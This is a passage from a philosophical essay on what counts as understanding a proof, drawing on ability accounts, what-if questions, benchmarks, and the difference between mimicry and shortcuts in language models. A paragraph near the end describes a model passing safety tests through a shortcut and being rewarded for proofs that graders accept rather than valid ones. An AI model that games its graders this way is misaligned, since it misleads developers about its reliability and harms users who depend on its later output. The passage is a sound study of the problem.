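To turn the model into usable tests, the team began with open-ended questions about three proofs from an introductory proof course, according to the grant record on Grantome. A small group of mathematics students answered them in interviews, and the team used their answers to develop the tests further. The project summary in AAAS's *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level* describes the resulting tests as valid and reliable. In the University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a lecturer outside the team reports using the model to write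 multiple-choice questions for a third-year analysis course. The lecturer says students found the questions quite hard, although the mean score was around 75%, which seems fairly high for questions that students can sometimes guess.

This is the most concrete behavioural criterion from outside AI for understanding a proof. It covers a good part of Avigad's list, but has no separate category for marking the key point or for motivating a step. Its seven categories also leave out two related kinds of comprehension: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and recognising why the obvious approach fails. Mathematicians mentioned both to Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, who had not found either in the education literature.

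Only the transfer question requires the reader to go beyond the original proof. A student who had memorised a good textbook commentary could answer most of the others.

### Leaving the implementation open

Avigad holds that a theory of mathematical understanding only has to describe the relevant abilities and explain how they produce what we observe. It can leave other fields to explain how brains, computer programs, neural networks or historical processes implement those abilities.

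Avigad's work on Euclid shows what a theory of these abilities might look like. Euclid proves that if you extend one side of a triangle, the angle this makes on the outside is greater than either of the two opposite angles inside. In the proof, he infers that one angle is greater than another because a certain line runs inside it. None of his axioms justifies this, and the reader gets it from the diagram. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma worked out which inferences of this kind the *Elements* allows. They depend on facts such as which side of a line a point is on, not on exact lengths or angles. The three did not try to explain how people extract these facts from a drawing. A psychologist could study that, and an AI researcher could try to train a system to write such proofs, both starting from the same description of the ability.

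Avigad prefers accounts based on mental representations to purely behavioural ones. Ignoring how a system is implemented seems to conflict with that preference, because it may leave only the system's behaviour to consider.

Avigad describes abilities by how they depend on one another. He treats an ability as a specification of a method, or of a family of methods, which may call on other methods as subroutines. Adding long numbers, for example, requires being able to add single digits and keep track of the columns. Knowing these dependencies tells us more about someone who can add than a list of correct sums would, but nothing about neurons or chips. Avigad can therefore reject a purely behavioural reading while remaining neutral about the implementation.

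The counting proof that √n is irrational, for any n that isn't a perfect square, needs a prime that appears an odd number of times in the factorisation of n. For 12 = 2² × 3 that prime is 3, and for 72 = 2³ × 3² it is 2. If a person's general ability to give this proof depends on their ability to factorise, they should fail when n is too big for them to factorise and succeed once they are given the factors. The factors wouldn't help someone who had memorised a separate proof for each n. Answers to questions can therefore give some indirect evidence of how abilities are organised.

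Avigad does not say how much detail about this organisation the theory should include. He once thought of describing abilities as procedures, like an outline of a computer program, but now considers this too fine-grained. If someone recognises that a statement about numbers is a case of a general theorem in algebra, the understanding lies in recognising it, whatever process led them there. That is plausible for a single act of recognition, but it leaves open when two processes differ enough to matter.

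### Artificial mathematicians

An ability account allows for machines that understand, and Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017) embrace this in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*. Building on Avigad's 2008 paper, they define understanding a mathematical object as having the abilities that count as appropriate and valuable for it in mathematical practice. They call this definition functionalist because it characterizes understanding by what it does rather than what it is made of.

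They argue for it partly through a dialogue. An Ideal Mathematician says that understanding a proof requires the correct mental model. A philosopher asks how she would find out whether a job candidate had one, and she admits that she would ask the candidate questions. She then objects that this confuses a symptom with a trait, because the abilities are only the outward sign of the mental representations that make them possible. The philosopher replies that we attribute representations to people only to explain what we see them do. The philosopher adds that we would not believe that a person with no mathematical abilities had the right representation of a proof, so it is odd to deny that a person with all the abilities understands the proof because they supposedly lack the representation.

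The first reply is weaker for language models than for people. It assumes that we can't look inside another mind, but researchers can record and alter the computations inside a network. In an earlier exchange, the machine tells the mathematician that she could inspect every step of its thinking, and she answers that this is difficult. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove have another argument, which doesn't depend on whether we can look inside. They ask what value a representation would have apart from the competence it gives. Anyone who denies that a fully competent system understands has to answer that question. Without an answer, they warn, the denial may be mere chauvinism, which people could equally direct at other ethnicities, genders or species.

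Delarivière and Van Kerkhove didn't think that the machines of their day had the abilities that make up understanding. One of their examples is Gelernter's early geometry program, which had to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. If AB = AC, then triangle ABC is congruent to its mirror image, triangle ACB, so the two angles are equal. They call this move ingenious, but say that the program didn't appreciate its ingenuity and that such appreciation played no part in finding the proof. On their account, the program must therefore have lacked some ability, such as telling an interesting proof from a dull one or looking for other problems where a mirror image would help.

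Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also reply to the objection that mathematical thinking is too informal for a computer. They argue that a programmer could automate mathematical thought without writing down rules for it. Meteorologists cannot find exact laws about clouds, but clouds would emerge from a good enough simulation of the molecules. Informal thinking might likewise emerge from many small processes that follow exact rules. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove concluded only that nobody had shown the project to be hopeless. Language models are much closer to what they had in mind than most theorem provers of 2017 were, because developers do not write rules for how a language model chooses the next step of a proof.

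### Which abilities, and how many

Two people can understand the same proof but do different things with it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove therefore require only a sufficient number of abilities, not a fixed list that everyone must have. Avigad likewise accepts that talk of understanding a concept is vague and depends on context, since we expect more of an expert than of a student. This matches how people use the word, but two people could then agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it understands. It would be more useful for them to say which abilities they care about.

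Understanding then comes in degrees, as it does for Hamami and Morris, but abilities may not fall on a single scale. It can therefore be unclear which of two readers understands a proof better. One might be able to prove the irrationality of any root you name but be unable to outline the argument, while the other outlines it very well but gets stuck on the cube root of 2.

Among students, it may be unusual to have some of these abilities without the others. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, asked students to summarise a proof and had judges compare the summaries in pairs. Davies argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduate mathematics has only one dimension. Alcock, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *The ability to reject invalid logical inferences predicts proof comprehension*, gave new undergraduates a reasoning task about statements of the form "if p then q"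 and then a test on a proof they had not seen before. Those who were better at rejecting invalid inferences tended to do better on the test. If abilities go together in this way, an examiner can ask a few questions and infer the rest. But a language model learns from very different material than students do, and it might summarise proofs very well without being able to adapt them. A test that works for students therefore needs checking again before anyone relies on it for models.

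It may also be unclear whose abilities these are. A model that uses Lean can justify any step it manages to formalise, but this ability may belong to the model and Lean together. Mathematicians also rely on colleagues, published results and pen and paper, and we do not usually count this against their understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* describes a strand of recent work that treats a mathematical community, rather than an individual, as the thing that understands. Someone who says that an AI system understands a proof should at least say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

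Hills's list includes explaining why p in one's own words, so an expert who explains badly seems to be a counterexample. Such an expert might immediately find the right prime for √72 and spot a bad step in somebody else's proof, yet give a hopeless lecture about either. If no particular ability is necessary, as Delarivière and Van Kerkhove hold, the expert's other abilities are enough. Hills also requires only that a person succeed in suitable circumstances, and perhaps a patient questioner would draw the explanation out. Language models, by contrast, are fluent and have seen many good explanations, so a clear explanation of a famous proof is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student.

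In a harder case, a student's tutor obtains the test in advance and teaches her a model answer to every question in the table above, so she gets full marks. This counts against the test rather than the ability account, which need not say that she understands the proof. Being able to justify a step means being able to answer challenges that nobody has prepared you for, and she can only recite seven answers.

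But how many unprepared challenges must she be able to meet? The tutor could go on to coach her on √3, the cube root of 2 and log₂3. If she starts to manage cases they have not covered, we would call this teaching. If she never does, each success comes from a stored answer. Were the coaching to cover every case, she would be like an imaginary table that lists a reply to every possible question, an old example used against behavioural accounts of the mind. Avigad can say that such a table lacks the organised abilities he means, but an examiner who sees only the answers could not tell whether those abilities are present.

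Examiners can at least ask questions that stored answers are unlikely to fit. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues use an example proof that involves choosing a number M. They worry that students could answer a question about it by matching symbols, so they suggest giving students a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would then fail.

For √2, one could ask why the proof uses divisibility by 2 and not by 7. The equation a² = 2b² gives no reason for 7 to divide a. If a = 3 and b = 1, for instance, the two sides are 9 and 2, which leave the same remainder when divided by 7, so remainders alone cannot rule the equation out. Divisibility by 3 does work, though a coached student who had learned the answer for 7 might say it doesn't. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and twice a square leaves 0 or 2, so the two sides can be equal only if both remainders are 0. Then 3 divides both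 a and b, so the fraction a/b wasn't in lowest terms. An examiner with a fixed answer key might well take marks off a student for saying that 3 works.

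## What-if questions about theorems

Asking why the √2 proof uses divisibility by 2 and not by 7 amounts to asking what would happen to the proof if we changed one thing in it. Philosophers of science have built an account of explanation on such questions. James Woodward designed the best-known version for causes and effects, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to theorems.

### Explanation and intervention

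Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertiliser it receives:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation is far from a law of nature, and it may be false of other plants. But on their account, it explains this plant's height if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with another litre of water, because it then shows what the height depends on.

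The extra litre has to come from an intervention, a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it would not be an intervention, because the damage affects the plant's height independently of the amount of water. Scientists try to approximate ideal interventions in controlled experiments.

An explanation therefore has to do more than show that the outcome was to be expected. Woodward (1997) wrote that it places the outcome among alternatives and shows how the conditions determine which one occurs. He calls the questions it answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions." This suggests that you understand why something is so to the extent that you can answer such questions about it.

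Some explanations answer more what-if questions than others. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a drop in metres to the time it takes in seconds. If you double the height, the fall takes √2 times as long. But the law gives wrong answers for a drop on Mars, or from a height comparable to the Earth's radius. Newton's laws cover both cases because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward call the Newtonian explanation deeper because it holds under a wider range of interventions. They add that depth can conflict with accuracy. A deep theory of plant growth might predict a particular plant's height less accurately than a crude formula does.

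They also consider a doctored version of Galileo's law that is right for a few chosen heights and wrong for those in between. It answers some what-if questions correctly, but they deny that it explains anything, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They suggest requiring correct answers for every value in some neighbourhood of the actual one. A language model that has memorised the answers to a few variations on a proof is much like the doctored law.

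### What can vary in a theorem

A plant could have had more water, but √2 could not have been rational, and nobody can intervene on a number. Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, argues that this difficulty arises because mathematical objects, unlike physical objects, have no properties that they might have lacked.

We can read a what-if question about a theorem in three ways. We can change the case or a hypothesis, such as replacing 2 with 12, and ask whether the theorem and its proof still hold. We can remove a step or a tool from the proof and ask whether the rest still works. Or we can take the question literally and suppose something impossible, such as that 13 is not prime. The first two kinds of question have ordinary mathematical answers, but philosophers disagree about whether questions that suppose something impossible have informative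 answers.

Changing the case also departs from the original account. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that an explanation's depth depends on how well it covers other possible states of the same object, and that covering other objects is the wrong sort of generality. In mathematics we have to settle for other objects, because 2 cannot turn into 12. Gijsbers accepts this and proposes that we vary the object instead of its properties.

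The philosopher Mark Steiner had already suggested something similar in 1978. He proposed that a proof explains a theorem if it uses a characterising property of something the theorem mentions, meaning a property that singles this thing out within a family of similar things. The proof must show that the result depends on this property. If we substitute another member of the family, the theorem should fail, and we should be able to see "how the theorem changes in response".

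Steiner's main example is the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. One proof uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for k, then adding k + 1 gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so it holds for k + 1. Another proof writes the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Steiner held that only the second proof is explanatory.

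Gijsbers shows the difference between the two proofs by changing the sum to 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1). Writing it forwards and backwards gives n columns that each add up to 2n, so the sum is n². The induction proof does not help here, because it can only confirm a formula someone has already suggested. If a reader claimed to have understood the forwards-and-backwards proof but had no idea how to add up the odd numbers, Gijsbers says, we would conclude that they had not understood it.

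Steiner's definition is vague about which family counts, and the symmetry that the second proof uses does not single out 1 + 2 + … + n, because many sums have it. Gijsbers therefore drops characterising properties and keeps the idea of variation. In this account, the theorem is explained by a proof recipe, a general procedure of which the proof is one application. The recipe here is that if the kth term from the start and the kth from the end always add up to C, the whole sum is nC/2. Gijsbers also requires that changing the input can change the result. Otherwise we could explain why 17 is divisible by 1 by pointing out that 17 is prime, although numbers that aren't prime are divisible by 1 too.

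The written proof doesn't include the recipe, so the reader has to supply it. Two language models can therefore print the same proof even though only one of them has the recipe.

### The square roots of other numbers

For the proof that √2 is irrational, Tychonievich (2011) gives a recipe in one line: for any prime p, write "p" for "2" and "multiple of p" for "even" throughout. Imagine a copier that has picked up the substitution but not the condition that p is prime. Asked about √n, it will write this:

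Suppose √n = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = nb², so n divides a², so n divides a. Write a = nc. Then nc² = b², so n divides b too, which is a contradiction.

Everything depends on the step from "n divides a²" to "n divides a".

The step is correct for n = 3, and the proof carries over. It also carries over for n = 6, although 6 is not prime. If 6 divides a², then 2 and 3 both divide a², so both divide a, and therefore 6 divides a.

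The argument must fail for n = 4, since √4 = 2. We can find the error by trying the fraction 2/1. With a = 2 and b = 1, the equation a² = 4b² is correct and 4 divides a², but 4 does not divide a.

For n = 12 the step fails at a = 6, although the theorem is still true and counting factors of 3 proves it. This error is easier to miss than the one about √4. No fraction equals √12, so there is no fraction to run through the argument, and one has to test the step separately.

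The copier's step is correct exactly when no prime appears more than once in the factorisation of n. If a prime p appears more than once, the step fails at a = n/p, since a² = n × (n/p²) is a multiple of n and a is not. For 4 this gives a = 2, and for 12 it gives a = 6. The theorem is true whenever some prime appears an odd number of times, so it is true for 12 even though the step fails there.

A bigger change is to move to another number system. Let Z[√−5] be the set of numbers x + y√−5, where x and y are whole numbers (possibly negative) and the square of √−5 is −5. It resembles the Gaussian integers, but here the step fails even for 2:

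(1 + √−5)² = −4 + 2√−5 = 2(−2 + √−5)

In Z[√−5], 2 divides the square of 1 + √−5 but not 1 + √−5 itself, because half of 1 + √−5 isn't in the system. The usual proof of the lemma about even squares fails here because it relies on every whole number that 2 does not divide having the form 2k + 1. In Z[√−5], a number that 2 does not divide can also have the form 2k + √−5 or 2k + 1 + √−5, and 2 divides the squares of numbers of the last form.

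√2 is still not a ratio of two numbers in Z[√−5], but the proof is different. Any such ratio has the form r + s√−5, where r and s are ordinary fractions, and its square is r² − 5s² + 2rs√−5. For this to equal 2, r or s must be 0. If r = 0, then −5s² = 2, which is impossible because the left side is not positive. If s = 0, then r² = 2, which the ordinary theorem rules out.

Here is how the copier does on all five problems:

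| Problem | Is the step correct? | Is the theorem true? | What the copier writes | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √3 | Yes | Yes | A correct proof | The same proof, with the lemma for 3 |
| √6 | Yes | Yes | A correct proof, perhaps with the false remark that 6 is prime | The lemma for 2 and for 3 separately |
| √4 | No | No | A "proof" that √4 is irrational | The failure at a = 2 |
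| √12 | No | Yes | An invalid proof | A count of factors of 3 |
| √2 in Z[√−5] | No | Yes | The original proof, now invalid | A different argument |

A grader who checked only the conclusions would mark the copier right on four of the five problems, but one who read the proofs would accept two. The one wrong conclusion is also the easiest error to avoid, because a copier with a slightly better memory would recall that √4 = 2. A more informative test is to tell a model that √4 = 2 and ask which step of the argument fails.

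Proofs differ in how many of these questions they help answer. Fermat's Library gives a general theorem that the kth root of a whole number m is rational only if m is a perfect kth power. One proof starts from aᵏ = mbᵏ, with a/b in lowest terms. If b were greater than 1, it would have a prime factor that also divides aᵏ and hence a, so a/b would not be in lowest terms. Therefore b = 1 and m = aᵏ. When m = 4 and k = 2, the argument gives a = 2 and b = 1, with no contradiction. So a single proof covers 3, 4, 6 and 12, along with all higher roots, and shows why perfect squares are the exceptions. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, it is deeper than the six-step proof about √2 because it treats as a variable something that the other proof leaves fixed, which is also why Newton's laws are deeper than Galileo's.

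### Taking something out of the proof

We can also keep the theorem and change the proof. If we drop the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms, for instance, we could go on cancelling 2s forever. Dropping the assumption that a and b are positive makes no difference, as long as b isn't 0. Both assumptions appear in the first line of the proof, and the wording doesn't show that one is essential and the other is a convenience. A reader who can say what happens without each of them therefore knows something that isn't in the text.

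The counting proof gives a less obvious example. The usual version relies on the uniqueness of prime factorisations to make "the number of 2s in a" well defined. The proof would still work without that fact, because we can define the number of 2s as the number of times we can halve a before reaching an odd number. If a is 2ⁱ times an odd number and b is 2ʲ times an odd number, then ab is 2ⁱ⁺ʲ times an odd number, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. So the counts still add up, which is all the proof needs. Someone who had memorised that the proof depends on unique factorisation would wrongly answer that it fails without it.

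### Supposing that 13 is not prime

Some philosophers defend the literal reading of what-if questions. Their favourite example is certain North American cicadas, which emerge every 13 or 17 years. The usual explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, is that prime life cycles help the insects avoid predators and competition for food. A 15-year cycle would regularly coincide with predators that appear every 3 or 5 years, but a 13-year cycle does not regularly coincide with any shorter cycle of more than one year. If this explanation works like the one about the plant, it should be true that if 13 had not been prime, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles.

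One standard view makes every sentence of this kind trivially true, because no possible situation fits the "if" part. It would then be just as true that if 13 had not been prime, the cicadas would have had 13-year cycles anyway. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, try to do better by treating impossible suppositions like ordinary ones. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, sets out their method before criticising it:

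1. Hold fixed as much of mathematics and of the physical world as possible without causing a contradiction.
2. Change the fact in question. To make 13 composite, replace multiplication with an operation that agrees with it everywhere, except that 2 times 6 is 13.
3. Follow the consequences. A 13-year cycle now coincides with 2-year and 6-year predators, so it is no longer a good way to avoid them.

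In 2020 the three extended the method to pure mathematics. The product of three consecutive numbers is always divisible by 6, because at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3. They argue that if none of 503, 504 and 505 were even, their product would not be even either, so 6 would not divide it.

Baron and colleagues' approach has a precedent in mathematics, where proofs often start from an impossible assumption, as the six-step proof does. But a proof by contradiction follows the assumption's consequences until it reaches a contradiction, whereas Baron and colleagues have to stop before that point.

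Kasirzadeh argues that they can't. Under the new operation, 2 × 3 is still 6 and 2 × 6 is now 13, so 2 × (2 × 3) = 13. But 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is still 12, so (2 × 2) × 3 = 12. Moving the brackets then gives 12 = 13. This derivation isn't quite decisive, because Baron and colleagues could reply that the new operation doesn't allow us to move the brackets, and then no contradiction would follow. However, an operation for which the brackets matter is not much like multiplication, which supports Kasirzadeh's broader complaint that a small change to arithmetic spreads very far. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* makes a related point, that after such a change the supposition is no longer about the natural numbers.

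Another of Kasirzadeh's objections seems more damaging. There are many ways for 13 not to be prime. If its only factor were 1, so that it did not even divide itself, a 13-year cycle would be at least as good at avoiding predators as it is now. The answer depends on which impossible arithmetic we choose, and Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose the one that gives the answer they expected. We can check a claim about the plant by giving it more water, but we have no comparable check here. Kasirzadeh also finds the example about 503, 504 and 505 uninformative, because its conclusion follows immediately from the supposition.

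Even if philosophers solve these problems, impossible suppositions will make poor test questions for a language model, because examiners would not agree on the answers. A related question is often better. "What if √2 were rational?" has no clear answer, but we can ask whether the proof works in the system of all numbers x + y√2, where x and y are whole numbers. In that system √2 is a ratio, √2/1, so the proof must fail. It fails at a = √2, because 2 divides a² but not a. The proof fails for √4 in the same way.

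### A benchmark with three levels

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose a test for people and AI systems, with what-if questions as its top level. They argue that we should judge understanding by what someone can do, as we do when we give students an exam, without requiring any particular internal mechanism. They provide a framework and guidelines, intended mainly for the natural sciences, and leave experts in each field to write the questions.

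The lowest level is what-questions, which call for information. For the √2 proof, one could ask what it means for a fraction to be in lowest terms. Why-questions come next and call for an explanation. Barman and colleagues recommend contrasts, such as why √2 is irrational when √4 is not, because the answers are harder to look up. What-if questions come in two kinds. For a weight on a spring, one can ask what would happen if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke. Replacing 2 with 12 is like changing the stiffness, and moving to Z[√−5] is more like breaking the spring. The score is the number of correct answers, with some questions counting more than others.

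Barman and colleagues argue against asking only what-if questions. They say that anyone who can answer these should also be able to answer why-questions, but not the other way round, so a test without the lower levels would treat partial understanding as no understanding at all. That seems right about partial understanding, but the claimed ordering is doubtful for theorems. Someone who has merely heard that √n is irrational unless n is a perfect square can answer every what-if question about which square roots are irrational without having seen a proof. A mathematical version of the benchmark would need to ask what happens to the argument as well as to the conclusion.

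Published answers are a further problem, because a model may have memorised them. Barman and colleagues advise test-writers to limit how much of the answer key gets onto the internet, but it is too late to do that for a proof this famous. Textbooks already cover other square roots, and Z[√−5] is a standard example in algebra courses.

Asking about a new number, such as √1372, helps to some extent. Since 1372 = 2² × 7³, the copier's step fails at a = 98, because 1372 divides 98² but not 98. Counting factors of 7 repairs the proof. Probably nobody has published that answer, but a model could have memorised the rule "find a prime that appears an odd number of times and count it", which works for every such number. Learning this rule is much better than learning a list of answers, but the rule is no use in Z[√−5], where factorisations are not unique. For example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 +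 √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits any further.

It is also hard to say which variations count as close to the original. Hitchcock and Woodward want correct answers throughout a neighbourhood of the actual case. Closeness is obvious for heights and litres of water. For the proof about √12, the nearest neighbours of 12 are numbers such as 18, 20 and 45, which are also one prime squared times another, rather than 11 and 13. An examiner therefore has to know what the proof depends on before choosing a fair range of questions.

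Barman and colleagues also suggest asking questions that nobody can answer yet and scoring the replies once the answers are known. This rules out memorisation, but the results take a long time to arrive.

### Whether understanding requires such answers

The case that understanding a proof requires being able to answer what-if questions rests on examples like Gijsbers's reader who cannot add up the odd numbers. A reader who has no idea whether the proof that √2 is irrational would work for √3 seems to have grasped little beyond the fact that each line follows from the ones before. Hills's list of abilities also includes reasoning about similar cases.

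Kareem Khalifa requires less for understanding. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) reports his view that you minimally understand why something is so if you believe that a certain explanation is correct, and it is at least approximately correct. You understand better as you grasp more of the explanations and how they fit together. By this standard, a student who believes that √2 is irrational because of the mismatch in the number of 2s has some understanding, even if √12 baffles her. Henk de Regt, one of the benchmark's four creators, emphasises skill in using a theory, yet the benchmark also credits people who can answer only the easier questions.

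Some of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for using the word "understand". But understanding a proof can't require answering any particular what-if question, since plenty of people understand the proof that √2 is irrational and have never heard of Z[√−5].

Some theorems may also leave nothing to vary. The philosophers Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu raised this objection to Steiner, with Kummer's test as their example. The test uses an arbitrary sequence of positive numbers to find out whether an infinite sum has a finite value. Since the sequence is arbitrary, it seems to have no special property to change. Gijsbers replies that we can change the requirement that its terms be positive, at least from some point on, because a sequence like 1, −1, 1, −1, … would not work. This is a good reply, and it suggests that any theorem with hypotheses gives us something to ask about.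 We can reasonably require someone who understands a proof to answer some questions of this kind about its hypotheses and main steps, without fixing which ones.

### Whether such answers are enough

If a model could determine, for any change we thought of, whether the theorem would still hold, which step of the proof would fail and how to repair it, it would be strange to insist that it did not understand the proof. But any actual test covers much less than this, and a system can do well on a large range of questions by unimpressive methods. For example, a short program can check whether the inference "n divides a², so n divides a" is correct for a given n by trying every a from 1 to n, since only the remainder of a on division by n matters. The program is right for every n, and not by luck, but it has no understanding of why the inference fails for 12 and holds for 6. It can't supply a repair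 either, but somebody could write a longer program that does.

Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, has broader doubts. He is willing to grant that impossible suppositions can have informative answers, but argues that accounts based on what-if questions make explanation too easy to achieve. He adds that more information about what depends on what can even make for less of an explanation. For example, a list of which square roots up to a million are irrational answers far more what-if questions than the counting proof for √2 does, but explains much less.

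Lange also objects that these accounts miss the direction of explanation. Gijsbers discusses the example of countable sets, whose members can be matched one to one with some or all of the natural numbers. The set of all pairs of natural numbers is countable, and we explain this by matching the pairs with the natural numbers. We could also start from the fact that the pairs are countable and infer that the natural numbers are too. Both arguments are valid, and both support correct what-if answers about other sets, but no mathematician would offer the second as an explanation. Gijsbers proposes to recover the direction from the definitions, since the natural numbers are countable by definition and the pairs are not. Gijsbers admits that the direction then depends on which definition mathematicians happened to choose. A model could answer the what-if questions in this example correctly and still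 get the direction of explanation wrong.

Zagier's one-sentence proof that a prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares provides a different kind of counterexample. The proof relies on a certain map having exactly one fixed point. What if the number isn't prime? The map still works as long as the number is not a perfect square, and it has one fixed point for each way of writing the number as a product of two factors, ignoring their order. There are three ways for 45, which are 1 × 45, 3 × 15 and 5 × 9. Three is odd, so the rest of the proof still works, and 45 = 3² + 6². There are two ways each for 21 and 65, and because two is even, the proof establishes nothing about either number. In fact, 21 is not a sum of two squares, but 65 = 1² + 8².

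Anyone with enough patience can work this out from the formulas for the map. They will then know exactly what the proof needs from the hypothesis that the number is prime, which many readers of the proof could not explain. But working this out does not help them see why anyone would think of the map.

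## What mimicry is, and arguments that a language model can do nothing else

The short program that tests the step "n divides a², so n divides a" by brute force doesn't understand why the step fails for 12. But nobody would call it a mimic, because it checks whether the step holds, whereas a mimic's process doesn't depend on what makes the proof work. A system can therefore fail to understand a proof without mimicking it, so showing that a language model isn't a mimic doesn't show that it understands anything.

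### From reciting to calculating

The simplest way to mimic the proof that √2 is irrational is to recite it. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the idea that language models work like look-up tables, which pair each input with a stored output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Similarly, a model that has stored only the six-step proof about √2 can't prove that √3 is irrational.

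A template covers more cases. The copier that takes the proof that √2 is irrational and replaces 2 with another number n is using a template, which gives a valid proof for √3 but not for √12.

Some researchers suspect that language models work more loosely, by retrieving the stored items that most resemble the question. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. The word "kitty" isn't stored, but it shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator returns the stored translation of "kitten", "chaton", which is right. It would also translate "mitten" as "chaton" if "mitten" weren't stored.

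A system could also combine many local rules of thumb. For example, it might have these rules for √n:

- If n is a perfect square, answer that √n is rational.
- If 4 divides n, write √n as 2√(n/4) and deal with n/4 instead.
- Otherwise, fill in the template.

These rules handle √12 correctly, because √12 = 2√3 and the template works for 3. They fail at √18. Since 4 does not divide 18, the system writes that 18 divides a² and so 18 divides a, which is false for a = 6. Adding a rule that takes out 9s would fix this, but the rules would then first fail at √50. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), some language models seem to do arithmetic with a similar "bag of heuristics".

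A general method has no such gaps. Write n as k²m, where k² is the largest square that divides n. Then √n = k√m, and the template works for m because no prime appears twice in the factorization of m. This covers 50 = 5² × 2, 1372 = 14² × 7, and every other whole number that is not a perfect square.

Reciting and filling in a template are clearly mimicry. The template is valid only if no prime appears twice in the factorization of n, but the copier prints the same text either way. The general method is clearly not mimicry, since it checks for repeated primes and acts on what it finds. The rules of thumb are harder to classify. They respond to a repeated 2 but not to a repeated 5, so a system that uses them mimics a proof for √50 but not for √12. It therefore seems best to apply the word "mimicry" to what a system does with a particular range of problems, not to the system as a whole. Beckmann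 and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly recommend asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task.

Reciting something is also compatible with understanding it. Most adults recite 7 × 8 = 56 from memory but could work it out if they had to. Yetman cites research showing that larger language models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data. So even a model that could derive the √2 proof has probably memorised it too.

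### Shortcuts

A system that looks for 4s but not for other squares has learned a shortcut. To define the term exactly, let f(x) be the right answer to problem x, and g(x) the answer that the system's rule gives. Let F be the familiar cases, which resemble the system's training data and the usual tests, and let W be the wider range of cases in which people will rely on the system. The rule g is a shortcut if:

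1. g(x) = f(x) for all or nearly all x in F;
2. g(x) differs from f(x) for many x in W;
3. g agrees with f on F because it tracks a feature that accompanies the right answer there, but not throughout W.

The last condition sets shortcuts apart from ordinary limits, such as running out of memory on long problems.

Suppose a system must say whether the step "n divides a², so n divides a" is correct for a given n. The right answer is yes exactly when no prime appears twice in n's factorization. The system might instead answer yes unless 4 divides n. An examiner who tests only n from 2 to 8 will find no errors, but the shortcut fails at 9, which divides 3² but not 3. Over all whole numbers, the shortcut is wrong about 14% of the time, because it says yes to 75% of them when the right answer is yes for only 6/π², or about 61%.

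The best-known example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof and convinced many educated people that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and badly when the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. Questioners unintentionally tensed up while waiting for the last tap and relaxed when it came, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed. The rule "tap until the person relaxes" gives the same results as adding, as long as the horse can see a person who knows the answer.

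In one machine-learning case, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It relied heavily on word overlap, and tended to answer yes if the second sentence used only words from the first. This often gives the right answer, as when "The student slept" follows from "The student slept in the library". But "The student thanked the teacher" does not follow from "The teacher thanked the student", which uses the same words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, report that BERT scored significantly below chance on problems designed to defeat such rules. Guessing would have scored at chance, so the low score is good evidence that BERT was relying on word overlap.

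Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on W. Yetman points out that BERT's failures outside the ordinary datasets hardly matter if we only want to explain how it does so well on those datasets, but they matter a great deal if we want to know whether it understands language.

Alignment researchers worry about shortcuts because developers use tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, and a model that relies on a shortcut passes those tests. More tests from F don't help, because the model passes those too. The failures appear later, when people use the system on other cases and may already depend on it. Suppose developers reward a model for informal proofs that expert graders accept. As long as the graders catch every error, "write a valid proof" and "write a proof that graders will accept" amount to the same goal. The goals differ for proofs that are too hard for the graders to check,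 which are the proofs people would most like the model's help with.

### Competence and performance

A system that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and its expression on a particular occasion performance. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test because she doesn't understand the wording of a question. Similarly, a language model might understand the √2 proof but submit Lean code that doesn't compile because someone renamed a Mathlib lemma after the model was trained.

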